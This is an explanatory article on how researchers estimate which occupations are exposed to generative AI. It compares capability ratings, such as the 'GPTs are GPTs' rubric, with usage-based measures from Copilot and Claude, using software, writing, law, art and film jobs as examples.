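# Which occupations are exposed to generative AI: software, writing, law, art and film compared

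## What does it mean for an occupation to be exposed to generative AI?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that produces text, computer code, images, sound or video in response to a person's instructions. Since 2023 economists have tried to estimate which kinds of work this software could change most, usually by giving each occupation an exposure score. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could make much faster, or for which people already use AI. Software and writing score high in most studies, while the scores for law, art and film vary between studies.

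*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, loosely defines exposure as the potential for AI to interact with a job. A high exposure score is not a forecast of job loss. The column describes the scores as conjecture, useful mainly because nobody yet has detailed measurements of how workers and firms use AI.

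### Occupations as lists of tasks

Older models of economic growth treat labor as a single input that firms combine with capital, so they don't distinguish a lawyer from a camera operator. The task approach, which Joseph Zeira began in 1998 and Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo later developed, divides production into tasks such as "draft contracts" or "test programs for errors."

*AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes the standard task-based model. A firm must complete a list of tasks to make one unit of its product. For each task, it compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine and picks the cheaper. If a worker earns w dollars an hour and needs h hours, the firm uses the machine once its cost falls below w × h. Suppose a paralegal who costs a law firm $60 an hour needs two hours to summarize a deposition. The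 firm switches to software when the full cost of using it, including the time someone spends checking the summary, drops below $120.

The worker and the machine are substitutes within a task but complements across tasks, because the firm needs every task done. The reviewers' example is an assembly line, where extra welding on the chassis cannot make up for missing brakes. This is why a task can be exposed while most of the job is not. A legal matter might need ten hours of a lawyer's time, four for research and drafting and six for meetings, negotiation and court. If AI makes research and drafting four times as fast, those four hours shrink to one, but the lawyer still has to work seven of the original ten. Whether the firm ends up with fewer lawyers depends partly on how much more legal work clients buy when it costs less.

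To apply the approach to real occupations, most US studies take lists of tasks from O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations, which holds about 19,000 task entries. O*NET scores each task's importance to the occupation and labels it core or supplemental. The lists are more varied than job titles suggest. The *Computer Programmers* entry includes assigning and reviewing other programmers' work, and training users. The *Camera Operators, Television, Video, and Film* entry includes writing new scripts for broadcasts and designing graphics, both supplemental, and has recently added flying drones to capture aerial footage. A chatbot can help write a script but can't do much to help fly a drone. An analyst's score for camera operators therefore depends partly on how much weight the analyst gives supplemental tasks.

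The task lists also go out of date. According to My Next Move's *Data sources for Film & Video Editors*, a page on a careers site that draws on O*NET, the task statements for this occupation date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. Studies that use those statements rate the job as editors described it in 2020, without any tasks that AI has since created.

Earlier research on automation sorted tasks by whether a programmer could write down the rules for them. Bookkeeping counted as routine and legal argument did not, so computers seemed to threaten clerks more than professionals. Generative AI weakens that distinction because a model can learn unwritten rules from very large collections of examples. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues propose sorting tasks into simple and complex instead. They count a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four criteria: how much knowledge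 it requires, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. More than 70 percent of the experimental studies they reviewed tested simple tasks, so there is less evidence on complex professional work than the number of studies would suggest.

### Exposure, automation, augmentation, adoption and displacement

Lawyers are a useful example of how to calculate exposure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* profile lists six typical duties. A language model could plausibly speed up three of them: researching legal issues, interpreting laws and rulings, and preparing documents. It would do less for advising and representing clients, communicating with judges and colleagues, or presenting a case. If every duty counts equally, exposure is 50 percent. An analyst who counted emails to colleagues as exposed, or who weighted duties by hours, would get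 a different number. Published studies use a written rubric to limit this discretion, but they do not eliminate it.

Automation means that AI does a task in place of a worker, as when an online retailer generates product descriptions from its catalog and publishes them without a copywriter. Augmentation means that AI helps a worker do the task, as when a software developer asks a model for a first version of a function, then tests it, corrects it and fits it into the rest of the program. The same task can be automated or augmented. If the retailer keeps a copywriter to rewrite the generated descriptions, it has augmented the copywriter's work, and the exposure score is the same in both cases.

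Adoption is the use of AI by workers and firms. A visual effects company might own AI software that can remove a safety wire from a film shot and still do the job by hand, because its contract with the studio forbids AI or because the result is not good enough for a cinema screen. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize most exposure measures for covering technical feasibility but leaving out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast adoption happens.

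Displacement occurs when workers lose work because AI now does it, as when a greeting card publisher stops commissioning drawings from an illustrator and generates them instead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* profile says that AI-generated illustrations may compete with illustrators, and it projects a 3 percent fall in jobs between 2025 and 2035 for the category that includes illustrators. Workers can lose a task without losing their occupation. The illustrator may find other commissions, and new technology also creates new tasks.

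Researchers measure exposure with three kinds of evidence. Capability ratings are judgments, made by people or by a language model, of whether AI could speed up a task. They can cover every occupation but depend heavily on the rater. Usage measures come from records of what people ask an AI system to do. They show real behavior, but typically on one company's product, so a chatbot's logs don't include the work an illustrator does with a separate image generator. In finished-work tests, experts compare an AI's complete deliverable, such as a legal brief or an edited video, with a professional's. These tests come closest to the job itself but cover only the assignments that someone has written and graded.

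### The official occupations in each field

Exposure studies usually score occupations as the federal government defines them. None of the five fields is a single occupation in that system, so the results depend on which occupations are counted in each field.

Software is the clearest example. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* profile, developers work out what users need and design the system, and writing code "is not their primary responsibility." Computer programmers turn those designs into instructions that a computer can follow, according to the bureau's *Computer Programmers* profile. The bureau says the duties overlap in some businesses, but it projects a 10 percent rise in developer jobs from 2025 to 2035 and a 6 percent fall in programmer jobs from 2024 to 2034. There are about 14 developers for every programmer,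 so a high exposure score for programmers applies to a small part of the field. Another 187,600 people work as quality assurance analysts and testers.

Writers and authors form one occupational category, and the bureau's *Writers and Authors* profile gives its size and makeup. Editors, reporters, technical writers and translators each have their own category. Screenwriters count as writers and authors, so a study of film occupations can easily miss them.

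In law, the main division is between lawyers and paralegals. Paralegals and legal assistants work with text: they organize files, conduct legal research and draft documents. Lawyers do this work too, but they also hold a license, advise clients and appear in court. A paralegal's tasks are therefore likely to score higher for exposure than a lawyer's, even when the two work on the same case. Paralegals also earn less, with a median wage of $61,010 in May 2024, compared with $151,160 for lawyers.

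Official job categories for artists are too broad to measure exposure well. Illustrators, whose work image generators imitate most directly, are in a single occupation with painters and sculptors that had 28,900 jobs in 2025. The wider group of craft and fine artists, with 53,400 jobs, also includes potters, glassblowers and tattoo artists, but not graphic designers. A score for "fine artists" averages across these different kinds of work, so it is probably too low for people who draw on a screen and too high for people who carve stone.

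Film work is spread across producers and directors, film and video editors, camera operators, actors, and special effects artists and animators. Most of these categories extend well beyond film. The bureau's *Producers and Directors* profile lists broadcasters and content providers as the largest employers, with 23 percent of the jobs, and its *Special Effects Artists and Animators* profile covers people who make video games as well as films. O*NET's *Industries* page splits producers and directors into four occupations, so a study that scores O*NET occupations has to average their scores to match them to federal job counts. The bureau groups camera operators with editors in its *Film and Video Editors and Camera Operators* profile. The careers site Career Girls, in *Film & Video Editor*, puts the number of video editors at about 49,400 in 2023.

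The table shows employment and the self-employed share for eight of these occupations. The employment counts come from the bureau and are for 2024 or 2025. The self-employed share for developers is an undated figure from the careers site My Future.

| Field | Official occupation | US jobs | Year | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software developers | 1,717,800 | 2025 | 3% |
| Software | Computer programmers | 121,200 | 2024 | 6% |
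| Writing | Writers and authors | 140,300 | 2025 | 65% |
| Law | Lawyers | 864,800 | 2024 | 12% |
| Art | Craft and fine artists | 53,400 | 2025 | 58% |
| Film | Producers and directors | 181,000 | 2025 | 20% |
| Film | Camera operators (television, video and film) | 36,400 | 2024 | 29% |
| Film | Special effects artists and animators | 51,900 | 2025 | 63% |

### Workers whom payroll data miss

The self-employed held 9.8 million of the economy's 170.3 million jobs in 2025, or 5.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share in software is close to that average, but among writers, artists and animators it is at least ten times as high. Those three occupations had about 245,600 jobs in 2025, and self-employed people held roughly 155,000 of them.

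Much of the research on AI and jobs relies on payroll data, the records of wages that employers pay, which leave out freelancers. If a magazine cuts the freelance illustrations it buys from twenty a month to five, its payroll and job vacancies stay the same. The California Unemployment AI Tracker, one of the tools that Equitable Growth discusses, has a similar gap because it follows claims for unemployment insurance, which self-employed people generally cannot file.

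The bureau's job counts include the self-employed. According to its *Employment Projections Data Overview*, the counts combine surveys of employers with figures for self-employed workers from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. Its wage figures come only from an employer survey, so the May 2025 median of $76,910 for writers and authors describes the roughly one-third of them who have an employer. The lawyers' median also leaves out owners and partners of unincorporated businesses, including some of the best-paid people in the profession.

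Employment data can miss lost work when people have more than one job. Many craft and fine artists hold another job because art sales alone may not support them. An illustrator who also teaches can lose half her commissions and still count as employed in official statistics, and the school's payroll won't change. To find such losses, researchers have to look at freelance platforms, surveys of artists or tax returns.

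## How do researchers rate what AI could do in a job?

Most exposure scores are ratings of what AI could do in a job. Economists were scoring jobs on their exposure to automation well before chatbots, and they still compare new scores with the older ones.

### Scores from before chatbots

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 to those they thought a computer could take over and a 0 to the rest. They acknowledge in the journal version that these labels were subjective. They then trained a statistical model on the labels to estimate the probability of computerization for 702 occupations. By their estimate, 47 percent of US employment was at high risk. That widely quoted figure depends on 70 yes-or-no judgments about entire jobs, and it doesn't show which parts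 of a job a machine would do.

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, tried to replace expert judgment with text by measuring how far the wording of patents overlaps with the wording of O*NET tasks. Webb extracted 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. If many patents contain a pair such as "classify images," a task described in similar words gets a high score. Webb first applied the method to software and industrial robots, and found that employment and wages had fallen in the occupations it marked as highly exposed to them, which is a better check than most exposure scores have had. However, the AI patents predate ChatGPT, and patents record what inventors chose to protect, which may differ from what a product can do.

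Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans used a third method, based on human abilities. According to *Labour saving automation and occupational exposure* (2023), a presentation that reviews these methods, they linked the Electronic Frontier Foundation's data on AI progress to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. The data cover applications such as image recognition and translation. Crowd workers judged how closely each application relates to each ability, such as written comprehension or manual dexterity. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities closely related to the applications.

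In 2023 Felten, Raj and Seamans published separate scores for language modeling and image generation, each based only on the crowd ratings for that application. Separate scores help in comparing writers with illustrators, because a single AI score can't distinguish exposure to chatbots from exposure to image generators. The two scores may still have a lot in common, since Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found that one underlying factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation across the applications in the original index.

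Researchers still use the ability-based approach. A European Commission working paper, *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), links 352 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 108 work tasks and 127 occupations. By this measure, exposure rose steeply in all occupational groups between 2008 and 2024 and was highest in skilled work.

The choice of method changes which workers look exposed. The research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) reports that earlier measures of computerization pointed to lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs, while newer ones based on AI capabilities point to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

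### The "GPTs are GPTs" rubric

The most widely used capability ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine. The researchers rated the 19,265 tasks then listed in O*NET, along with 2,087 more general work activities that many of those tasks share.

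Their test is whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The rater imagines a worker of average skill with a laptop and the usual software. The model in the rubric can handle about 2,000 words of context and knows nothing about the past year unless the user supplies it. Each task then goes into one of four classes:

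- E0, no exposure: the model would not halve the time, or would lower the quality. Tasks that need a great deal of in-person contact belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone could halve the time. Examples are writing or editing text and code, translating, and summarizing a document of moderate length.
- E2, exposure given added software: a chatbot alone would fall short, but the rater can easily imagine software built on the model that would halve the time. One example is a program that summarizes earlier cases in an area of law and drafts research memos for a firm.
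- E3, exposure given image ability: the time would fall significantly if the worker also had a system that could view, caption and create images.

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in all their analyses, so their scores don't separate image generation from other added software. They also specified that the image system could not take in video, so a rater who followed the rubric would have had no reason to give AI credit for sorting through film footage.

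The researchers call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary." They chose it because they guessed that real time savings would be smaller than the estimates, and because raters could interpret it easily. In the researchers' own trial labeling, it roughly matched whether the software could do the core of a task.

Both people and GPT-4 did the rating. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but had little experience of most of the occupations, and they mostly rated general work activities without knowing which job each belonged to. GPT-4 was given the occupation with every task it rated. The researchers used a slightly different prompt for it, adjusted so that its ratings would agree with a sample of human labels.

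People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8 percent of the time on whether a task was E1. But each put only about 15 percent of tasks in that class, and two raters labeling at random at those rates would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22, rising to 0.59 when E2 tasks counted half and 0.65 when they counted fully. Two kinds of task common in legal work were the hardest to rate: those such as negotiation, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help, and those such as counseling, where a rule or norm calls for human judgment.

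### Alpha, beta and zeta

Eloundou and colleagues turned the classes into three scores for each occupation. E1 and E2 here stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks in those classes, with E3 tasks included in E2:

- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha counts only what a chatbot can do alone, and the researchers treat it as a lower bound. Beta, their preferred score, gives half credit for what AI could do with software that someone would still have to build, buy or connect to the firm's systems. Zeta is the upper bound because it assumes that all of this software exists.

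Suppose a legal assistant has six equally weighted tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time needed to draft routine letters and summarize short memos, so those two tasks are rated E1. Answering questions about a long case file and looking up recent rulings need added software, and reading scanned exhibits needs the ability to process images, so those three are rated E2. Escorting witnesses to court is rated E0.

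- alpha = 2/6 = 0.33
- beta = (2 + 0.5 × 3)/6 = 0.58
- zeta = (2 + 3)/6 = 0.83

The beta of 0.58 is the midpoint between counting two of the six tasks as exposed and counting five, so it does not correspond to any set of tasks.

Task weights also change the result. In most of their occupation scores, the researchers gave O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. If the two E1 tasks were core and the other four supplemental, the legal assistant's alpha would rise to 0.50 and beta to 0.69.

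### The 2023 headline

Using the beta measure, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. In the human ratings, only 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but 49 percent did when tasks that needed added software counted in full.

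These results are for the technology of early 2023. When the labeling took place, the models available to the public through ChatGPT belonged to the GPT-3.5 family. The authors did not predict when firms would adopt the technology or distinguish between automation and augmentation. They also warned that their analysis would be largely invalid if a list of tasks poorly describes how people do a job. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of how researchers use the ratings, notes that researchers often drop such cautions when they apply the scores to later years and other purposes.

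### The International Labour Organization's index

In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published an index based on the international classification of occupations, so its results apply to countries that have no equivalent of O*NET (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and jobs*). The index also gives workers a larger role. It draws on Polish labor data, a survey of workers and reviews by experts, and ranks occupations by how automatable their tasks are (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*). According to EUI's *ILO Working Paper*, the researchers then used several AI tools to extend the survey answers to other tasks and to balance the views of experts against those of people who do the jobs.

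The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four levels, or gradients. The chart in Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* also shows two other categories, minimal exposure and no exposure. About one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3 percent are in the highest gradient. Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs* reports that the share of workers in exposed occupations is 11 percent in low-income countries and 34 percent in wealthy ones.

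Even the wealthy-country share is far below the 80 percent in "GPTs are GPTs," but the two figures measure different things. An occupation counts toward the 80 percent if at least a tenth of its tasks pass the halving test, which is a low bar. The ILO's categories are based on how automatable an occupation's tasks are, and AI can halve the time a task takes without being able to automate it.

### Do newer models give the same ratings?

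If a capability rating measures something about the job, different competent raters should give similar scores. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested this in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by repeating the "GPTs are GPTs" exercise with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, using the same rubric and tasks for each model. The average exposure score ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and the models gave the same label to only 57 to 73 percent of tasks. The share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3 to 51 percent, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Northwestern University, where Yin works. For example, Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

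Yin and colleagues then used the competing scores to estimate AI's effect on employment, using a difference-in-differences design that compares employment changes in more and less exposed groups. The estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the rating. For counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant fall in employment, while another's gave a rise too small to distinguish from zero. Yin describes the second result as a predicted gain in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), but an insignificant estimate is weak evidence of gains, so it is safer to read it as showing no clear effect.

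Yin and colleagues also object to the design itself, because it uses a language model to rate what language models can do. Using several models only partly answers this objection. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nine Raters, One Index* that models probably learn from the same published discussion of which jobs AI will affect. If that discussion is wrong, all the models may be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their ratings would not reveal the error.

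Other tests had more favorable results, at least for rankings. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupation groups, then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was to their job. The models ranked the jobs similarly, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model.

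The form of the rating may explain some of the difference between the two studies. "GPTs are GPTs" assigns each task a single class. Henseke and colleagues had models assign a probability to each of the four classes, so the ratings could reflect uncertainty. When they used the original rubric with one of their nine models, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with its ratings in the new format, lower than the correlation between any two of the models. The single-class ratings were also worse at predicting which workers reported using AI.

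With other rubrics, models' scores have agreed closely. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025), the correlations between reasoning models exceeded 0.8, and the index correlated at 0.72 with the "GPTs are GPTs" scores despite a completely different prompt. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Its occupation scores from three models had correlations of at least 0.965. High agreement shows that the models apply a rubric consistently, but their shared answers could still be wrong.

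Changing the time-saving threshold, like changing the model, affects exposure levels much more than rankings. Henseke and colleagues normally counted a task as exposed if AI could cut its time by a quarter. When they raised the threshold to a half, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the ranking of workers by exposure barely changed. They therefore use each worker's rank instead of the score in their analyses. For the same reason, a claim that lawyers are more exposed than camera operators is more reliable than a claim that a given percentage of workers is highly exposed.

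### Credit for software that does not exist yet

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) examined the half credit in beta in *Who Counts as Exposed?* They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate 18,796 O*NET tasks. They kept the halving test and the four classes but updated the description of the technology to an imagined AI system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Looking up current facts therefore no longer needs added software, as it did under the 2023 rubric.

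They also varied two parts of the method. In some runs, they gave each model context, which consisted of recent news and research passages about the task, facts about the workplace, and instructions to split the task into steps and rate it by the step that takes the most time. Under those instructions, a building inspection would be rated unexposed if most of the time goes to walking through the building, even if AI could write the report in seconds. They also either averaged the seven models equally or calibrated the average by giving more weight to models whose ratings best matched records of what people use Claude to do.

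With the usual half credit for E2 tasks, the calibrated version with context puts 30.1 million US workers, or 23.0 percent, in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 36.2 million, or 27.7 percent, in the 2023 GPT-4 ratings. The difference depends on how much credit E2 tasks get. The table shows how many workers, in millions, are in occupations scoring above 0.5 at different amounts of credit. Both new versions in the table include context.

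| Credit for E2 tasks | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | New ratings, equal average | New ratings, calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The new ratings count more exposed workers than the 2023 ones if added software gets no credit, but far fewer if it gets full credit. In 2023, GPT-4 put 41.4 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, while the new models with context put only 12 to 24 percent there. Six of the seven new models also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. The 2023 total therefore depends much more on the credit, and it more than triples when the credit rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

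Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle how much credit is right, because the answer depends on whether the index is meant to describe AI as it is or as it could become. Henseke and colleagues found some evidence for AI as it is by comparing how strongly British workers' reported use of AI rises with each type of exposure. In their main model, exposure that depends on added software or image ability counted for about a third as much as direct exposure, but for most of their nine models the margin of error included a half. Changing the credit also made almost no difference to how well the index predicted AI use. This suggests that half credit is tolerable for describing who uses AI now, but it does not show how much credit to give for software that nobody has built.

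The calibrated figure of 23.0 percent calls for caution because Claude users had done only about 8 percent of the tasks in the calibration data. The fit therefore favored models that gave low ratings, and just over half of the final weight went to the most conservative one. The equal average, which Mouchel and colleagues recommend for describing capability rather than adoption, is 29.9 percent, slightly above the 2023 figure. Without context, it rises to 52.8 percent. They also acknowledge that their models are fairly small and may underrate larger systems, and that no human raters validated the labels.

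Updating the scores matters because economists still use the 2023 ratings in studies of employment in 2026. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that they can rerun it as the technology changes.

### Do the scores only measure desk work?

Rai questions whether the scores measure the right thing, even if they are consistent. Across 773 occupations, Rai compared the "GPTs are GPTs" ratings and the Felten index with simple measures of how much each job depends on cognitive and manual abilities. The Felten index had a correlation of 0.85 with cognitive ability and −0.91 with manual ability, while the "GPTs are GPTs" ratings had correlations of 0.70 and −0.83. Rai's results suggest that both scores mostly separate desk jobs from manual ones, which economists could have done without any information about AI.

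This affects any study that uses the scores to look for effects of AI. Jobs that depend on thinking and writing also differ from manual jobs in pay, education and how easily people can work from home, among other things. If employers cut back on remote hiring, hiring in exposed occupations would fall, and a researcher could mistake the drop for an effect of AI. Rai found that both scores rise with pay, but that the relationship reverses after accounting for cognitive ability.

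Remote work has already caused this kind of problem. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, AI exposure has a correlation of 0.54 with how easily a job can be done from home. Henseke and colleagues at first found that job postings in exposed British occupations fell after 2022, whichever of the nine models rated exposure. After they allowed for remote work, the ratings from seven of the nine models showed a significant rise in postings, and the combined estimate was close to zero.

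A good measure should show some overlap with cognitive ability, which partly answers the objection. Language models process text and code, so editors should score as more exposed than roofers. The overlap is also incomplete, since a correlation of 0.70 means that cognitive ability accounts for about half of the variation in the "GPTs are GPTs" ratings. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rises with the importance of writing and programming in an occupation but falls with the importance of science and critical thinking. All four are cognitive skills, so the ratings distinguish between kinds of cognitive work.

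A stronger test of a rating is whether it predicts AI use among jobs or tasks that all look suitable for AI. Mouchel and colleagues took only the tasks that GPT-4 had rated E1, E2 or E3 and checked whether a higher rating picked out the ones that people use Claude for. The 2023 ratings were barely better than chance, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new ratings scored between 0.64 and 0.67. A capability rating can therefore do more than separate desk work from manual work, but the 2023 ratings do little more than that at the level of single tasks.

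Webb's patent score largely avoids Rai's objection because its correlation with cognitive ability is only 0.13. That doesn't make it a better measure of exposure to generative AI, and Rai notes that the score's validity is untested. Rai also reports a correlation of 0.03 between Webb's score and the Felten index, while Schaal reports 0.31.

The objection is weaker when comparing two desk occupations. Software developers and lawyers both do mainly cognitive work, so a gap between their scores probably reflects something else, such as how much of the day they spend writing code or meeting clients. The objection is stronger in film, where editors work at a screen and camera operators spend much of their time on set, so a difference in their scores could mostly reflect how physical the work is.

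## How do researchers measure what AI already does at work, and how well?

Usage measures and finished-work tests are closer to real work than capability ratings, but each leaves some of that work out.

### Microsoft's AI applicability score

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, builds an exposure score from 200,000 anonymized conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. Half are a random sample of all conversations. The other half are conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which the researchers used only to measure user satisfaction.

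To link conversations to occupations, the researchers matched each conversation to work activities in O*NET, which sorts its tasks into 332 broader activities that many occupations share. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user was trying to do and another of what the AI did. Software then ranked the 332 activities by how closely their wording resembled each summary, and GPT-4o went down the ranking, 20 activities at a time, deciding whether each one applied. On average, a conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's side.

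The user's goal and the AI's action often differ, and in 40 percent of conversations they had no activity in common. If a homeowner asks how to stop a tap from leaking, the goal is a repair, while the AI's action is explaining technical instructions. This conversation would raise a plumber's score on the user's side and a repair-manual writer's score on the AI's side. Tomlinson and colleagues use the difference to separate occupations that AI mostly assists from those whose tasks it may perform directly, such as media occupations.

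Matching conversations to activities is imprecise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two people labeling the same conversations scored about 0.51, and the software scored about 0.40 when compared with people. The researchers attribute the low agreement to unclear boundaries between activities.

For each occupation, they then add up the following product over all its work activities:

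score = sum of (covered × completion × scope × importance)

- Covered is 1 if the activity accounts for at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. A conversation that matches several activities is split equally among them.
- Completion is the share of those conversations in which the AI finished what the user wanted, as judged by a language model.
- Scope is the share in which the AI showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.
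- Importance is the activity's weight in the occupation, based on O*NET ratings.

They calculate the score once for user goals and once for AI actions, leaving physical tasks out of the second, and average the two. The table shows one of these two calculations for an imaginary editor with three activities, using invented figures.

| Activity | Share of Copilot use | Completion | Scope | Importance | Contribution |
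|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 2% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Checking facts | 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Managing staff | 0.01% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The editor scores 0.39. That score would stay the same if people used Copilot ten times as much for editing text, because that activity is already over the threshold, but it would rise by 0.04 if use for managing staff rose to 0.05 percent. The researchers chose the 0.05 percent threshold because it left the fewest occupations with either all or none of their activities covered, which makes the score better at telling occupations apart. Other thresholds barely change the order of occupations, but they do change the scores, so a score of 0.39 doesn't mean that AI can do 39 percent of an editor's job.

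Completion is the weakest part of the measure. On a separate set of chatbot conversations, people's agreement with the language model's completion judgments was low, but so was their agreement with each other. However, the model's judgments correlate strongly with users' thumbs up and thumbs down ratings, at above 0.75.

Across occupations, the score has a correlation of 0.73 with the "GPTs are GPTs" ratings. Proofreaders and software developers are among the occupations where the two measures differ most, and for both, Copilot use suggests more exposure than the 2023 raters expected.

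Some readers took the score as a list of jobs that AI would eliminate. Microsoft's reply, *Applicability vs. job displacement*, says the study does not support that conclusion. It also acknowledges that the researchers could hardly tell work conversations from leisure ones. A student who asks Copilot to fix the grammar in an essay therefore raises the score for editors just as a publishing house would.

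### Anthropic's observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) introduced a different usage measure, called observed exposure. It combines the O*NET task lists, records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and the 2023 "GPTs are GPTs" ratings.

A task counts only if it was classed in the 2023 ratings as something a language model could speed up, alone or with added software, and people have used Claude for it often enough for work. It gets full weight if people have fully automated it, for example by building Claude into a company's own software, and half weight if Claude only assists. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

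Suppose a claims clerk spends 40 percent of the day entering data, 30 percent writing letters and 30 percent on the phone. If companies use Claude to automate the data entry, clerks use it for help with the letters, and nobody uses it for the calls, the clerk's observed exposure is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.55.

By Anthropic's figures, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed coverage, which requires actual use, is 33 percent. The 2023 raters classed authorizing drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal restrictions, missing software or the need for a person to check each step could explain such gaps. About 30 percent of US workers are in occupations with no observed coverage, including cooks and bartenders.

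The feasibility test removes much less, because tasks that the 2023 raters classed as unexposed account for only 3 percent of Claude use. But it makes the measure depend on ratings from when GPT-3.5 was the usual model, so a task that the raters thought impossible counts as zero even if people now use Claude heavily for it.

Anthropic checked the score against job growth forecasts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Occupations with 10 points more observed exposure have forecast growth 0.6 points lower, while the 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. This is mild support at best, because the forecasts are judgments about the future, and agreement with them is weaker evidence than a match with what has happened to jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory's own comparison of unemployment found no clear effect of exposure.

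### A platform's users are not the workforce

Both measures depend on who uses the product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared the occupations that appear in Claude conversations with those of American workers. Computer and mathematical work makes up 3.4 percent of US employment, but 32 percent of conversations in the consumer version of Claude and 52 percent in the enterprise version. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

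To test whether the source of the conversations matters, Yin and Ogut built ten versions of their exposure scores that differed only in that source. Some used Claude's consumer or enterprise records from different months, and one used Microsoft Copilot. They ran each version through the same difference-in-differences analysis of US employment from 2015 to 2024. With the earliest consumer records from Claude, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. With the latest records, the fall was 0.22 points. With enterprise records instead of consumer ones, the estimated effect became positive. The work people do was the same in every version, so the differences come from the mix of users and what they were using Claude for.

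They also tried correcting the exposure scores. They divided each occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment, which gives about 9.4 for computer and mathematical work and 0.08 for food preparation, and then divided the occupation's exposure score by that ratio. The estimated effect on employment shrank by 93 percent for Claude, to a level they could not distinguish from zero. For Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, it shrank by 42 percent and remained significant. The same correction cut the link between Anthropic's score and the official growth forecasts by nearly half.

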